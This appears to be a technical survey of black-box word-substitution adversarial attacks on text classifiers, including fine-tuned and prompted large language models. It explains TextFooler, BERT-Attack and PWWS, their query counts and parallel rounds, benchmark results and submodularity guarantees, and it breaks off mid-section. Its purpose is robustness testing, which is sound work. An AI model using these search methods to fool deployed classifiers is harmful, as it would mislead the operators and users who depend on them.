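# Why black-box word-substitution attacks run slowly on large language models, and how they have been parallelised

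## How word-substitution attacks test a language model

A word-substitution attack tests how robust a text classifier is. A program takes a text that the classifier labels correctly, swaps some of its words for near-synonyms, and checks whether the label changes. If it does, but a human reader would still give the text its original label, the altered text is an adversarial example. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" was replaced with "Spotless", it rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

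The program can find out which words matter only by querying the classifier, which takes a few dozen queries for a sentence and often hundreds for a long review. It cannot write many of these queries until it has the results of earlier ones. The whole search takes seconds per text on BERT, but it can take many minutes on a large language model with about sixty times as many parameters. Researchers working on faster attacks study what takes up that time and how much of it testers can save.

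### What the tester can see

Testers call the model under test the victim model. In a white-box attack they have its weights and can compute directly which words its answer depends on. In a black-box attack they can only send inputs and look at outputs. How much the output contains makes a large difference. A score-based attack receives the probability that the victim gives to each label, so it can tell that a swap has pushed "positive" from 99% down to 80% even though the label has not moved. A hard-label attack receives the chosen label and nothing else. (Usage varies a little: Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, note that some authors call the score-based setting "grey-box".)

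A large language model generates text, so testers first have to turn it into a classifier, either by fine-tuning it or by prompting it. In *TF-Attack*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on labelled film reviews, after which it classified 96.95% of unseen reviews correctly. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B with an instruction and the text, then mapped the words of the reply to a label.

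Either kind of classifier can supply scores if the tester has access to token probabilities. The model computes a probability for every possible first token of its reply. The tester takes the probabilities of, for example, "positive" and "negative" and rescales them to add up to one. If the tester receives only the finished reply, the setting is hard-label. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *LBA* that most real-world APIs, the interfaces through which programs call hosted models, return no confidence scores.

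The standard loop relies on scores, which hard-label attacks don't have, so they need a different kind of search. Guo and colleagues' method begins by swapping in random synonyms until the label changes, which usually damages the text more than necessary. It then restores original words and keeps trying small changes, while counting how often each position appears in successful examples.

### The two-stage loop

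Trying every combination of replacements is impractical. A text with *W* words and *T* possible replacements for each has (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). For a twenty-word sentence with ten replacements per word, that is more than 10²⁰. Most attacks therefore work greedily. They rank the words by importance, then change them one at a time in that order and keep the changes that help the attack.

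The table shows such a loop applied to the example sentence. The first and last scores are the published ones, and the rest are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Query | Text sent to the victim | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect performance by the actor | 0.99 |
| 2 | performance by the actor | 0.61 |
| 3 | Perfect by the actor | 0.93 |
| 4 | Perfect performance the actor | 0.98 |
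| 5 | Perfect performance by actor | 0.99 |
| 6 | Perfect performance by the | 0.95 |
| 7 | Ideal performance by the actor | 0.90 |
| 8 | Flawless performance by the actor | 0.97 |
| 9 | Spotless performance by the actor | 0.00 |

Query 1 gives the starting score. Queries 2 to 6 each leave out one word, and the fall in score is that word's importance. The fall is 0.38 for "Perfect", 0.06 for "performance", 0.04 for "actor" and almost zero for the others. The first stage ends with this ranking. In the second stage, the program starts with the top-ranked word, "Perfect". It looks up candidate replacements, tries each one in the sentence, and stops when it finds that "Spotless" changes the label.

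If "Spotless" had also failed, the program would have kept "Ideal", the candidate with the lowest score, and moved on to "performance". Its next queries would have been variations on "Ideal performance by the actor", which it could not have written before it had the answers to queries 7 to 9. It had likewise needed the ranking before it could send those queries.

### TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS

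Three versions of this loop are the usual reference points and are still in use. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a robustness benchmark for models that classify the nodes of a network, uses the TextAttack software library to run two of them, TextFooler and PWWS.

Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as in the table. A word's importance is *F*_Y(*X*) minus *F*_Y(*X* without the word), where *F*_Y(*X*) is the victim's score for the correct label *Y* of text *X*. If the deletion alone changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word up the list. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "when". For each remaining word, it takes up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, using word vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.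 Candidates must have the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered sentence must stay similar enough to the original. When several candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by replacing each one with BERT's mask token, instead of deleting it, and measuring the fall in the logit, the raw number that the victim later converts into a probability. It works only on a set percentage of the top-ranked words. Its candidates come from a second copy of BERT, which belongs to the tester. One pass over the text gives the most probable words at every position, so the candidates fit their context. The text goes in unmasked because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit equally well. The attack stops at the first candidate that changes the label.

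PWWS stands for probability weighted word saliency and comes from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. For a name it also considers a name of the same type that is frequent in texts with other labels. What sets it apart is the order of work. PWWS tries every candidate for every word in the original text before it decides where to start, and notes for each word the best substitute and the drop Δ*P* that it causes. It also measures the word's saliency *S*, the drop when an "unknown" token takes the word's place. Words then go in order of

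*H*_i = softmax(*S*)_i × Δ*P*_i

where the softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to one. Two saliencies in the same text can differ by at most 1, so no weight can exceed another by more than a factor of *e*, about 2.7, and large differences in Δ*P* settle the order. All that remains is to put the chosen substitutes in, one after another, until the label changes. The price is that PWWS picks each substitute without regard to the swaps that will surround it.

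| Attack | How it probes a word | What decides the order | Source of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | deletes it | fall in score | neighbours among synonym vectors |
| BERT-Attack | masks it | fall in logit | predictions of a masked language model |
| PWWS | marks it as unknown | saliency × best substitute's drop | WordNet, plus names of the same type |

The ranking stage takes at least one query per word, but in one test it made TextFooler much more effective. Jin and colleagues removed the stage and picked words at random, keeping the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews was then 68.3%, against 11.5% with the ranking. The random version might have caught up by changing more words, but a text with more changed words is a worse test.

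### Limits on meaning and grammar

An altered text reveals a classifier's error only if the correct label hasn't changed. One of Ren and colleagues' examples changes "this movie was funny" to "this movie was laughable", and a classifier that switches from positive to negative is arguably correct. Attacks therefore filter their candidate substitutions. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, and discards candidates that move the vector too far. BERT-Attack removes known antonyms in sentiment tasks and otherwise relies on its language model to propose sensible words, though Li and colleagues concede that some proposals are antonyms or irrelevant.

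These filters pass many altered texts that are ungrammatical or don't clearly preserve the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.28, where 4 means "agree". In half of the altered texts, including "A grates, lanky flick", a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings, 0.91 out of 1 on short reviews, but they had asked whether the two sentences were similar. Two sentences that differ in a single word look similar even when that word reverses the meaning, so asking whether the meaning was preserved seems better.

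Morris and colleagues then tightened the limits until human judges, on average, roughly agreed that the meaning survived. This required a minimum similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, along with the grammar checker. With the same search, success against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Much of the classifier's apparent fragility therefore came from permissive limits, so a gain in speed means little if the faster attack also accepts worse substitutes.

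### Measures and test sets

The main measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of correctly classified texts for which it changes the model's label. Some papers instead report the model's accuracy after the attack, which gives the success rate when compared with the original accuracy. For example, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, a success rate of 85% (77.3/90.9). Papers also report the share of words changed, which was 6.1% in that case, or about 13 words per review, and usually a similarity score from a sentence encoder.

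Researchers report an attack's efficiency as average queries per text or as wall-clock time. Yoo and colleagues use the number of queries as a stand-in for running time, which makes results comparable across machines. But a query count leaves out the time the attack spends running its own sentence encoder or language model, and it is the same whether the attack sends 500 queries together or one by one.

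The number of queries also depends on the attack's limits, and stricter limits can raise or lower it. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence filter, queries on short reviews fell from 166 to 131 per text because the attack found a working substitute sooner. When Morris and colleagues made all the limits stricter, queries also fell, from 77 to 27, because few candidates were left to try. Query counts are therefore useful for comparing search methods only when the limits are the same.

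Four English test sets recur throughout this literature. The query counts below are the developers' own, per text, against BERT.

| Test set | Contents | Average words | TextFooler queries | BERT-Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | one-sentence film reviews, positive or negative | 20 | 166 | – |
| AG News | news items in four topics | 43 | 357 | 213 |
| Yelp | customer reviews, positive or negative | 152 | 827 | 273 |
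| IMDB | full film reviews, positive or negative | 215 | 1,134 | 454 |

These lengths come from Jin and colleagues, and other papers report different ones. Ren and colleagues give 325.6 words for IMDB and 278.6 for AG News, while *TF-Attack* gives 73 for AG News. Longer texts need more queries, so the number of queries per text means little without the text length.

### Why evaluators need speed

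Testers commonly attack 1,000 texts from each test set. At TextFooler's rate on IMDB, running one attack method against one victim model takes about a million queries. If each query took a second and none overlapped, the run would last nearly two weeks. Comparing several attacks or several versions of a model multiplies the number of queries. Ghosh and Rusert add that slow attacks prevent researchers with few or no GPUs from checking published results or testing their own defences.

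Adversarial training needs far more queries. Developers attack the training texts, add the successful examples to the training set with their correct labels, and train the model on them. TextAttack's version regenerates the examples at intervals to match the model's current weaknesses. The IMDB training set has 25,000 reviews, so a single pass at the same rate would need about 28 million queries. Yoo and colleagues conclude that a faster attack may be preferable for this purpose even if it succeeds less often.

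It is less clear whether the training is worth the effort. Jin and colleagues trained BERT on TextFooler's examples, and its accuracy under attack on MR rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues, in *Reevaluating*, added 7,382 such examples to the same training set and found no significant change in robustness. With regenerated examples, a small non-BERT classifier in the TextAttack paper went from 2% to 30% accuracy under TextFooler, but its accuracy on unaltered text dropped from 77% to 62%. For the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, Li and colleagues report in *TF-Attack* that their attack's success rate on IMDB fell from 86.1% to 70.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell by under two points. On AG News, the attack's success rate fell by less than two points and ordinary accuracy fell by ten.

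## Queries and rounds that each search algorithm needs

An attack can be measured by its total number of queries, which determines how much computing the victim model needs, and by its number of rounds. A round is a set of queries that the tester can send together because none depends on the result of another. An attack with 401 queries may have only 11 rounds. It takes 401 times as long as a single query on hardware that handles one query at a time, but would take only 11 times as long on hardware that could handle any number at once.

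### Which queries have to wait

A query has to wait for an earlier answer only if its text depends on that answer. In the example "Perfect performance by the actor", the tester can write queries 1 to 6 (the original sentence and the ranking queries) in advance. The program needs the original sentence's score to calculate how far the score fell in each ranking query, but it can do that once all six answers have arrived. Queries 7 to 9 depend on the ranking but not on each other's results, so the nine queries fit into two rounds.

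Longer texts follow the same pattern. The starting query and all the ranking queries form one round, however many words there are. All the candidates for one position form another, and the candidates for the next position have to wait for its outcome. A position takes a round even if its word stays the same. For example, the pseudocode by Jin and colleagues shows that TextFooler keeps a replacement only if it lowers the score, which can't be checked until the queries for that position have been answered.

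A tester could avoid the wait between rounds by sending the queries for every possible outcome at once. With 20 candidates at each of two positions, the first position can end in 21 ways (one of the 20 replacements, or no change). Covering them all takes 440 queries in one round, instead of 40 queries in two. Three positions take 9,260 queries in one round. Researchers who work on the theory of parallel search study how far better methods can reduce the number of rounds without adding so many queries.

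Waiting is worthwhile only if one edit changes what the attack should do next. In *PARSE*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) measured how easily the importance ranking shifts. They deleted only the least important word from each of 500 texts and ranked the remaining words again. An average of 72.4% of the words changed position in the ranking on Yelp reviews, and 45.5% did on the short MR reviews. The averages cover three small classifiers, which all showed the same pattern.

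These percentages overstate how unstable the ranking is. When a word moves from tenth place to fifth, it pushes five others down by one, and all six count as unstable. Zhan and colleagues also found that words mostly trade places with others of similar importance, so an old ranking is probably still a good guide to which words matter a lot and which hardly matter. TextFooler settles the replacement at one position before searching for the next, but the experiment does not show whether an edit at one position changes the best replacement at another.

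### From the formulas to the rounds

Yoo and colleagues give worst-case formulas, without constant factors, for how the number of queries grows in five search algorithms. *W* is the number of words and *T* is the largest number of candidates for any word. The number of rounds follows from how each algorithm works, where *k* is the number of words it tries to change.

| Search algorithm | Queries grow as | Rounds |
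|---|---|---|
| Greedy with importance ranking | *W* × *T* | *k* + 1 |
| Full greedy search | *W*² × *T* | *k* |
| Beam search, keeping *b* texts | *b* × *W*² × *T* | *k* |
| Genetic search, *p* texts, *g* generations | *g* × *p* × *T* | *g* + 1 |
| Particle swarm, *p* texts, *g* iterations | *g* × *p* × *W* × *T* | *g* + 1 |

Greedy search with importance ranking is the two-stage loop that TextFooler and BERT-Attack use. It needs one round for the ranking and one for each word it tries to replace.

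Full greedy search tries every candidate at every position, without ranking the positions first. It keeps the single best edit, then repeats the process on the edited text. Each edit takes one round of up to *W* × *T* queries, so an attack that has to change every word takes *W* rounds and up to *W*² × *T* queries in total. Beam search keeps the best *b* texts after each round instead of one, and extends all of them in the next. This makes the rounds about *b* times larger but doesn't increase their number.

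Genetic search works on a population of altered texts. To make a new generation, it picks pairs of texts, preferring those with better scores, and mixes the words of each pair into a "child". It then chooses a random word in each child, tries the candidates for that word, and keeps the best. Once the program has the scores for one generation, it can write all the texts to be tried in the next, so each generation needs one round. The starting population needs one more round. In TextAttack's code, if no candidate for the chosen word improves the child, the search tries another word, which can add rounds.

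Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population of texts. Each text copies some words from the best version it has reached so far and from the best version any text has reached. The algorithm then scores every candidate at every position of every text and randomly picks one edit for each text, favouring edits that help more. Each iteration again needs only one round, or two if the program first checks whether the copying has already changed any text's label. The factor *W* in the formula makes these rounds very large.

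The number of rounds in the two population methods, unlike in the other three, doesn't depend directly on how many words must change, because a child can inherit edits from both parents and a moving text can copy several words at once.

### A text of 200 words

Suppose a text has 200 words with 20 candidates each, and the attack succeeds after changing ten words. Greedy search with importance ranking needs one query for the original text, 200 for the ranking and 10 × 20 for the replacements, assuming it changes every word it tries. That makes 401 queries in 11 rounds.

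Full greedy search begins with 200 × 20 = 4,000 queries. Since it never changes the same word twice, the next round covers 199 words, the one after that 198, and so on down to 191. The total is

20 × (200 + 199 + … + 191) = 39,100

queries in 10 rounds, without the query that checks the original label. This is an upper limit, because filters for meaning and grammar remove some candidates before the victim sees them. Full greedy search saves one round compared with the ranked version and needs almost a hundred times as many queries.

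PWWS, as Ren and colleagues published it, needs only two rounds, because it makes all its choices from scores on the unedited text. The first round contains the original text, 200 versions with one word marked as unknown, and all 4,000 candidates, for a total of 4,201 queries. The program can then build the texts with one replacement, two replacements, and so on up to 200, send them all together in the second round, and take the first one that changes the label. The published algorithm tests these texts one by one, although this is not necessary.

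The three greedy methods differ in what they recompute after each edit. Full greedy search recomputes both which word to change next and what to replace it with. The ranked version keeps its initial ranking of the words and recomputes only the replacement. PWWS recomputes neither, so its queries don't have to wait for the result of an earlier edit.

Real hardware can process several queries at once, but not an unlimited number. TextAttack sends texts to the model in batches of 32 by default, according to its *Goal Functions API Reference*. The table converts the example into batches of this size. The figures for the two population methods are based on the settings that Yoo and colleagues used, 60 texts and a full 20 iterations, although a successful attack usually stops sooner.

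| Search algorithm | Queries | Rounds | Batches of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with importance ranking | 401 | 11 | 17 |
| PWWS as published | 4,400 | 2 | 139 |
| Full greedy search | 39,100 | 10 | 1,226 |
| Beam search, keeping 8 texts | 284,800 | 10 | 8,900 |
| Genetic search | 24,800 | 21 | 778 |
| Particle swarm | 4,804,000 | 21 | 150,125 |

With batches of 32, greedy search with ranking needs far fewer batches than PWWS. Having only two rounds does not help PWWS, because the first alone fills 132 batches. PWWS would need fewer batches than ranked greedy search only if each batch could hold about 470 texts. The number of rounds sets a lower limit on an attack's running time, and the attack gets close to that limit only when the hardware can process a whole round at once.

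BinarySelect looks for important words by repeatedly halving the text. This reduces the number of ranking queries, but each new halving depends on the result of the previous one.

Software can add waiting time that the algorithm doesn't require. When TextAttack ranks words for PWWS, it makes a separate call for each word's candidates, so the example takes 200 calls in a row, although all 4,000 queries are independent. Its particle swarm code does the same for each text in the population, and a comment in TextAttack describes this step as "very slow". Running times measured with such code include some delay that a programmer could remove without changing the attack.

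The number of queries can also overstate how much computation the population methods need. These methods often return to a text they have already scored, and TextAttack then looks up the stored result instead of running the model again. In an account of the library's design, Morris and colleagues report a test on 100 short texts with BERT as the victim. Genetic search made 1,029 queries per text, of which 736 were repeats, so the model had to process only 293. Particle swarm made 3,745, of which 3,080 were repeats, leaving 665. In their first paper on TextAttack, Morris and colleagues report that storing results alone made genetic search five times faster. Greedy search with ranking gains little from this, since nearly every text it writes is new.

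Jin and colleagues also ran TextFooler's ranked search on real and fake news articles averaging 885 words. Against BERT, it needed 4,403 queries per article, or 5.0 per word, compared with 5.3 per word on IMDB and 8.3 on MR. The number of queries thus grows roughly in line with length, as the formula predicts. The number of rounds also grows. TextFooler changed 11.7% of the words in these articles, or about 104 words, which takes more than a hundred rounds. If the ranking takes the first 886 queries, the later rounds average at most about 34 queries each. Most of the waiting on long texts therefore comes from running many small rounds one after another.

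### The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues

The formulas don't show which algorithm finds the most adversarial examples, but Yoo and colleagues tested this by attacking two models, BERT and a smaller recurrent network. They used 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 MR reviews and 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. They didn't limit queries in the main comparison.

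Every algorithm was run on the same three search spaces. A search space is the set of altered texts that an attack may use, and it depends on the source of the candidate words and the filters they must pass. The candidates came from neighbouring word vectors, WordNet, or HowNet, a hand-built database that describes words by basic units of meaning. A replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the similarity thresholds were all 0.9. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries for BERT on Yelp.

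| Search algorithm | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order of words | 29.9%, 61 | 53.9%, 118 | 72.3%, 279 |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 54.3%, 238 | 91.9%, 364 |
| Greedy, ranked by PWWS score | 35.3%, 259 | 58.2%, 395 | 95.1%, 1,300 |
| Full greedy search | 39.5%, 810 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| Beam search, keeping 8 texts | 42.7%, 5,546 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 95.6%, 19,810 |
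| Genetic search | 37.6%, 5,098 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 74.9%, 28,971 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

Search algorithms that succeed more often need many more queries. With word vectors, beam search uses 29 times as many queries as ranking by deletion and raises the success rate by nine percentage points. Particle swarm uses 107 times as many and raises it by 13.5 points. Genetic search is a poor choice. Across the 15 combinations of victim model, test set and search space, it used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one.

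PWWS needed more queries than full greedy search in 8 of the 15 combinations and was slightly less successful on average. However, the benchmark used the PWWS score only to order the words, and then tried the candidates again in the edited text. The version that could run in two rounds skips this second trial, and the benchmark doesn't show how many fewer attacks would succeed as a result.

Random order can do almost as well as the deletion ranking, depending on the source of substitutes. Jin and colleagues had found that it made TextFooler far weaker, but they had fixed the share of words that the attack could change. Yoo and colleagues set no such limit, and random order came within four points of the ranking with word vectors and within half a point with WordNet. It made up part of the difference by changing more words. With word vectors, it changed 8.2% of the words in reviews that every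 algorithm attacked successfully, compared with 6.9% for the ranking. With HowNet, random order was almost 20 points behind.

The number of words changed also affects the number of rounds. Full greedy search changed only 3.4% of the words in these reviews, half as many as the ranked version. In a 135-word review, that is four or five words instead of nine. The 200-word example assumed ten changes for both, which made full greedy search look worse than it is. On Yelp, it probably finishes in about half as many rounds as the ranked version, with an average of very roughly 160 queries per round.

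Yoo and colleagues recommend greedy search with ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search for texts of a sentence or two. They base this advice on query counts, so it suits hardware that a small batch already keeps fully busy. A tester whose hardware could process a few hundred texts almost as fast as one might do better with full greedy search, even on long reviews. The benchmark didn't measure time, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

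Zhan and colleagues measured time as well as queries in a similar comparison on a single GPU, and the attack with the fewest queries wasn't the fastest. They attacked 500 Yelp reviews with HowNet candidates, using a small convolutional network as the victim. Ranking by deletion took 234 queries per text and 1,289 seconds in total. Trying the words in reading order took fewer queries, 191, but 1,802 seconds, and random order took 252 queries and 3,503 seconds. Ranking was probably faster because its queries go out together and need no check for similarity of meaning, whereas the unranked attacks send many small rounds of candidates, each of which a second model must check. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of batching from that of the similarity check.

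On very short texts, the formulas don't reliably predict which algorithm needs fewer queries. On SNLI with word vectors, full greedy search needed 7 queries on average and the version with ranking needed 22. Strict filters leave many words with no candidates, and when fewer than one candidate per word survives, trying them all takes fewer queries than ranking the words. When Yoo and colleagues limited the number of queries on Yelp and MR, the best algorithm depended on the limit. At the lowest limits, random order did better than the deletion ranking, because the ranking uses one query per word before the first replacement. The ranked version did best at somewhat higher limits, and full greedy search and beam search did better than it as the limit rose further.

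### Why the search space must stay the same

In the benchmark, the success rate depends more on the candidate words than on the search algorithm. With candidates from word vectors, it ranges from 29.9% for random order to 47.2% for particle swarm. Switching the candidates to HowNet raises the success rate of ranking by deletion from 33.7% to 91.9%. HowNet gives the algorithm more altered texts to choose from, and some of them are further from the original in meaning.

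A paper that introduces both a new search algorithm and a new source of candidates can therefore report a large improvement that does not come from the search. Yoo and colleagues found this problem in earlier work. For example, when Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with genetic search, the two attacks used different models to filter the altered texts. In another paper, the new method had no filter for meaning, while the older method it beat had one. A looser search space often also lets an attack succeed after replacing fewer words, and so in fewer rounds.

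The averages from Yoo and colleagues count queries only for successful attacks. This is still common practice, and *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) does the same. A failed attack usually takes many more queries, because it tries every word before it stops. For the text of 200 words, a failure with the ranked version takes 4,201 queries and 201 rounds, ten times as many queries as the success and 18 times as many rounds. On Yelp with word vectors, two thirds of the attacks failed, so the figure of 189 queries is not enough to estimate how long a full test would take. Counting only successes also puts the stronger algorithms at a disadvantage, since their averages include difficult texts on which the weaker ones failed.

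### Early stopping in a parallel run

An attack that sends one query at a time can stop in the middle of a round, as soon as a candidate changes the label. In the example, if the successful candidate is equally likely to be anywhere in the last list of 20, this saves nine or ten of the 401 queries on average. A parallel attack sends all 20 at once, so it can't save these queries, but this doesn't make it slower. If several candidates change the label, it can also choose the one that best preserves the meaning, as TextFooler does. The beam search code in TextAttack likewise scores the whole list before it checks for success, so it can stop only between rounds.

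Larger rounds waste more queries. The last round of full greedy search in the example contains 3,820 queries, and on average about half of them would be unnecessary if only one candidate worked. When PWWS sends all its remaining texts at once, about 190 of them have more replacements than the attack needed. These extra queries may use otherwise idle capacity on a tester's own GPU, but the tester pays for them on a hosted model that charges for each query.

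Early stopping also means that some texts finish long before others. If a program starts a group of texts together and waits for all of them, one slow text can hold up the rest for 200 rounds. TextAttack's parallel mode avoids this by having each GPU attack one text at a time and take the next from a queue when it finishes. Morris and colleagues say the speedup is proportional to the number of GPUs. Running attacks in parallel shortens a test of 1,000 texts, but each attack still goes through the same rounds.

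## What theory says about how few rounds are enough

Greedy search with ranking takes one round for each word it tries to change. Whether a better method could skip most of these rounds depends on how edits affect each other. If each edit's effect didn't depend on the other edits, a tester could measure all of them in one round and combine the best. If edits could interact in any way, the best combination might consist of edits that look useless one at a time, and the tester might have to try nearly every combination to find it. Most of the theory covers a case in between, in which edits can weaken but never strengthen each other.

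### Diminishing returns

Mathematicians call a function of a set submodular if it has diminishing returns: adding an item to a large set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set within it. Suppose *f*(*X*) is the victim's score for a wrong label after the edits in the set *X*. For *f* to be submodular,

*f*(*X* ∪ {*e*}) − *f*(*X*) ≥ *f*(*Y* ∪ {*e*}) − *f*(*Y*)

must hold for every set *Y* that contains *X* and every edit *e* outside *Y*.

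In "Perfect performance by the actor", changing "Perfect" to "Ideal" raised the score for "negative" from 0.01 to 0.10. Suppose changing "performance" to "acting" in the original sentence raises the score by 0.05. If the function is submodular, this edit can add at most 0.05 after the change to "Ideal", so the two together reach at most 0.15. If they reached 0.40, the change to "acting" would have added 0.30, and the function would not be submodular.

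Submodularity saves time because an edit that adds little now can't add more later. The search can drop it for good.

### A guarantee for greedy search

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to text attacks in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. Each set *S* contains positions in the text, not particular replacements, and *f*(*S*) is the highest score the wrong label can reach when the attack may change only the words at those positions. Allowing one more position can't lower this maximum, so *f* never falls as the set grows. The attack looks for the set of at most *k* positions with the highest *f*(*S*).

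This problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. The proof uses an artificial classifier in which each word stands for a number, and replacing the word changes its number to zero. The best attack leaves numbers whose sum is as close as possible to a target, so finding it would solve the subset sum problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

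If *f* is submodular, however, greedy search always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score. At every step, some position closes at least 1/*k* of the gap between the current score and the best one. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the gap remains, which is always less than 1/*e*, or 37%.

Greedy search can reach a large share of the best possible score and still fail to produce a successful attack. With two labels, the wrong label needs a score of at least 0.5. If the best possible score is 0.7, greedy search might stop at 0.44 and fail. The guarantee ensures success only if the best possible score is at least 0.79.

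Lei and colleagues then set out to prove that *f* is submodular for two simplified classifiers. One is a convolutional network whose filters score each short window of words. The network takes a weighted sum of each filter's highest score. The theorem assumes that the windows don't overlap, that no weight is negative and that no replacement lowers any filter's score. It also leaves out the final softmax, so the guarantee applies to raw scores, not probabilities. Returns diminish because the network keeps only the highest score from each filter. If a filter's highest score is 2, an edit that gives some window a score of 5 adds 3. If an earlier edit has already raised the highest score to 4, the same edit adds only 1.

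The proof has a gap, though, because it equates the difference between two maxima with the maximum of the differences, which is valid only when each word has a single possible replacement. A network with three filters, A, B and C, shows what can go wrong. All the weights are 1, and all three filters score 0 on the original text. Word 1 has two possible replacements: one raises A and B to 1 each, and the other raises C to 1.5. Word 2's only replacement raises A to 1, and word 3's only replacement raises B to 1.

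| Words the attack may change | Highest total score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.5 |

Word 3 adds 0.5 if the attack can already change word 1, but 1.0 if it can already change words 1 and 2. The example meets every condition of the theorem, so the theorem can fail when a word has several candidates, and TextFooler considers up to 50 for each word.

The theorem can also fail when a window holds more than one word, even with one candidate per word. Suppose a filter scores one window at 0 and another at 1, and two edits in the first window each add 1 to its score. Either edit alone leaves the highest score at 1, but the two together raise it to 2. The theorem is therefore certain to hold only for single-word windows with one candidate per word. Lei and colleagues used three-word windows in their experiments.

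The other classifier is a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word and updates a hidden state. The theorem applies when this state is a single number, the weights on it are positive, and the activation function is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly. This excludes the common ReLU activation. Several candidates per word cause no problem here, because each word affects the state through one number and the candidate with the highest number is always the best.

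The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units, so their theorem does not cover it. Neither theorem covers transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models, and there appears to be no similar proof for them. In a transformer, every word can change how the network processes the others.

### Tests on trained models

In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) checked trained models for diminishing returns. Each of their sets contains particular replacements, at most one per position, so it corresponds to one text and takes one query. They give an example from BERT trained on IMDB, with the replacement words "get" and "cinema".

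| Replacements made | Probability of "negative", in millionths |
|---|---|
| none | 24.32 |
| "get" | 27.24 |
| "cinema" | 26.64 |
| both | 31.41 |

"Get" adds 2.92 millionths to the probability on its own and 4.77 millionths after "cinema", so the function is not submodular. The softmax can cause this by itself, because a probability close to zero grows almost exponentially with the raw score. But it doesn't explain the whole increase here, because "get" multiplies the probability by 1.12 on its own and by 1.18 after "cinema", which means its effect on the raw scores also grows.

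Liu and colleagues then checked 100 random texts from each of three test sets: AG News with a convolutional network, the short film reviews of SST-2 with a recurrent network, and IMDB with BERT. Only one of the 300 texts, from SST-2, had a submodular function. A text fails this test if it has even one tiny violation, so the result doesn't show how strongly edits reinforce each other.

Lei and colleagues compared greedy search with a method that ignores interactions between edits. This method estimates the effect of each edit from the victim model's gradient and adds the effects together. When each attack could change up to 20% of the words, it succeeded on 9.1% of Yelp reviews, against 45.0% for greedy search. Some of the difference probably comes from poor estimates, since a gradient describes only very small changes and replacing a word with a synonym can be a large one. A black-box attack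 that measured the effect of each edit directly might come closer to greedy search's success rate.

Liu and colleagues also give a guarantee that doesn't require submodularity. It applies to local search, which tries every way to add, remove or exchange one replacement, makes the best change, and repeats until no change helps. The guarantee weakens as the strongest reinforcement between any two edits grows. Suppose a text has 200 words with 20 candidates each, and the search and the best possible attack each make ten replacements, with none in common. The formula then multiplies that reinforcement by about 40,000, so it guarantees nothing if even one pair of edits adds 0.000025 more together than separately.

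The limit on the number of rounds is more useful. All the changes that local search considers in one step can be sent to the model together, so each step takes one round. If each step has to raise the wrong label's probability by at least 0.05, there can be at most 20 steps, whichever model is attacked. The search may still stop before the label changes.

Being able to undo edits seems to help. With TextFooler's candidates on MR, local search succeeded against BERT on 92.9% of texts and the ranked greedy search on 78.6%, but local search needed 614 queries instead of 128. When Liu and colleagues ran local search without removals and exchanges, it consistently succeeded less often.

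### Algorithms that need fewer rounds

In the theory of parallel search, an algorithm's adaptivity is the number of rounds it needs when the number of queries per round can grow at most polynomially with the number of items, *n*. Greedy search needs *k* rounds to choose *k* items. Until 2018, every known method that guaranteed a fixed share of the best score needed rounds in proportion to *n* in the worst case.

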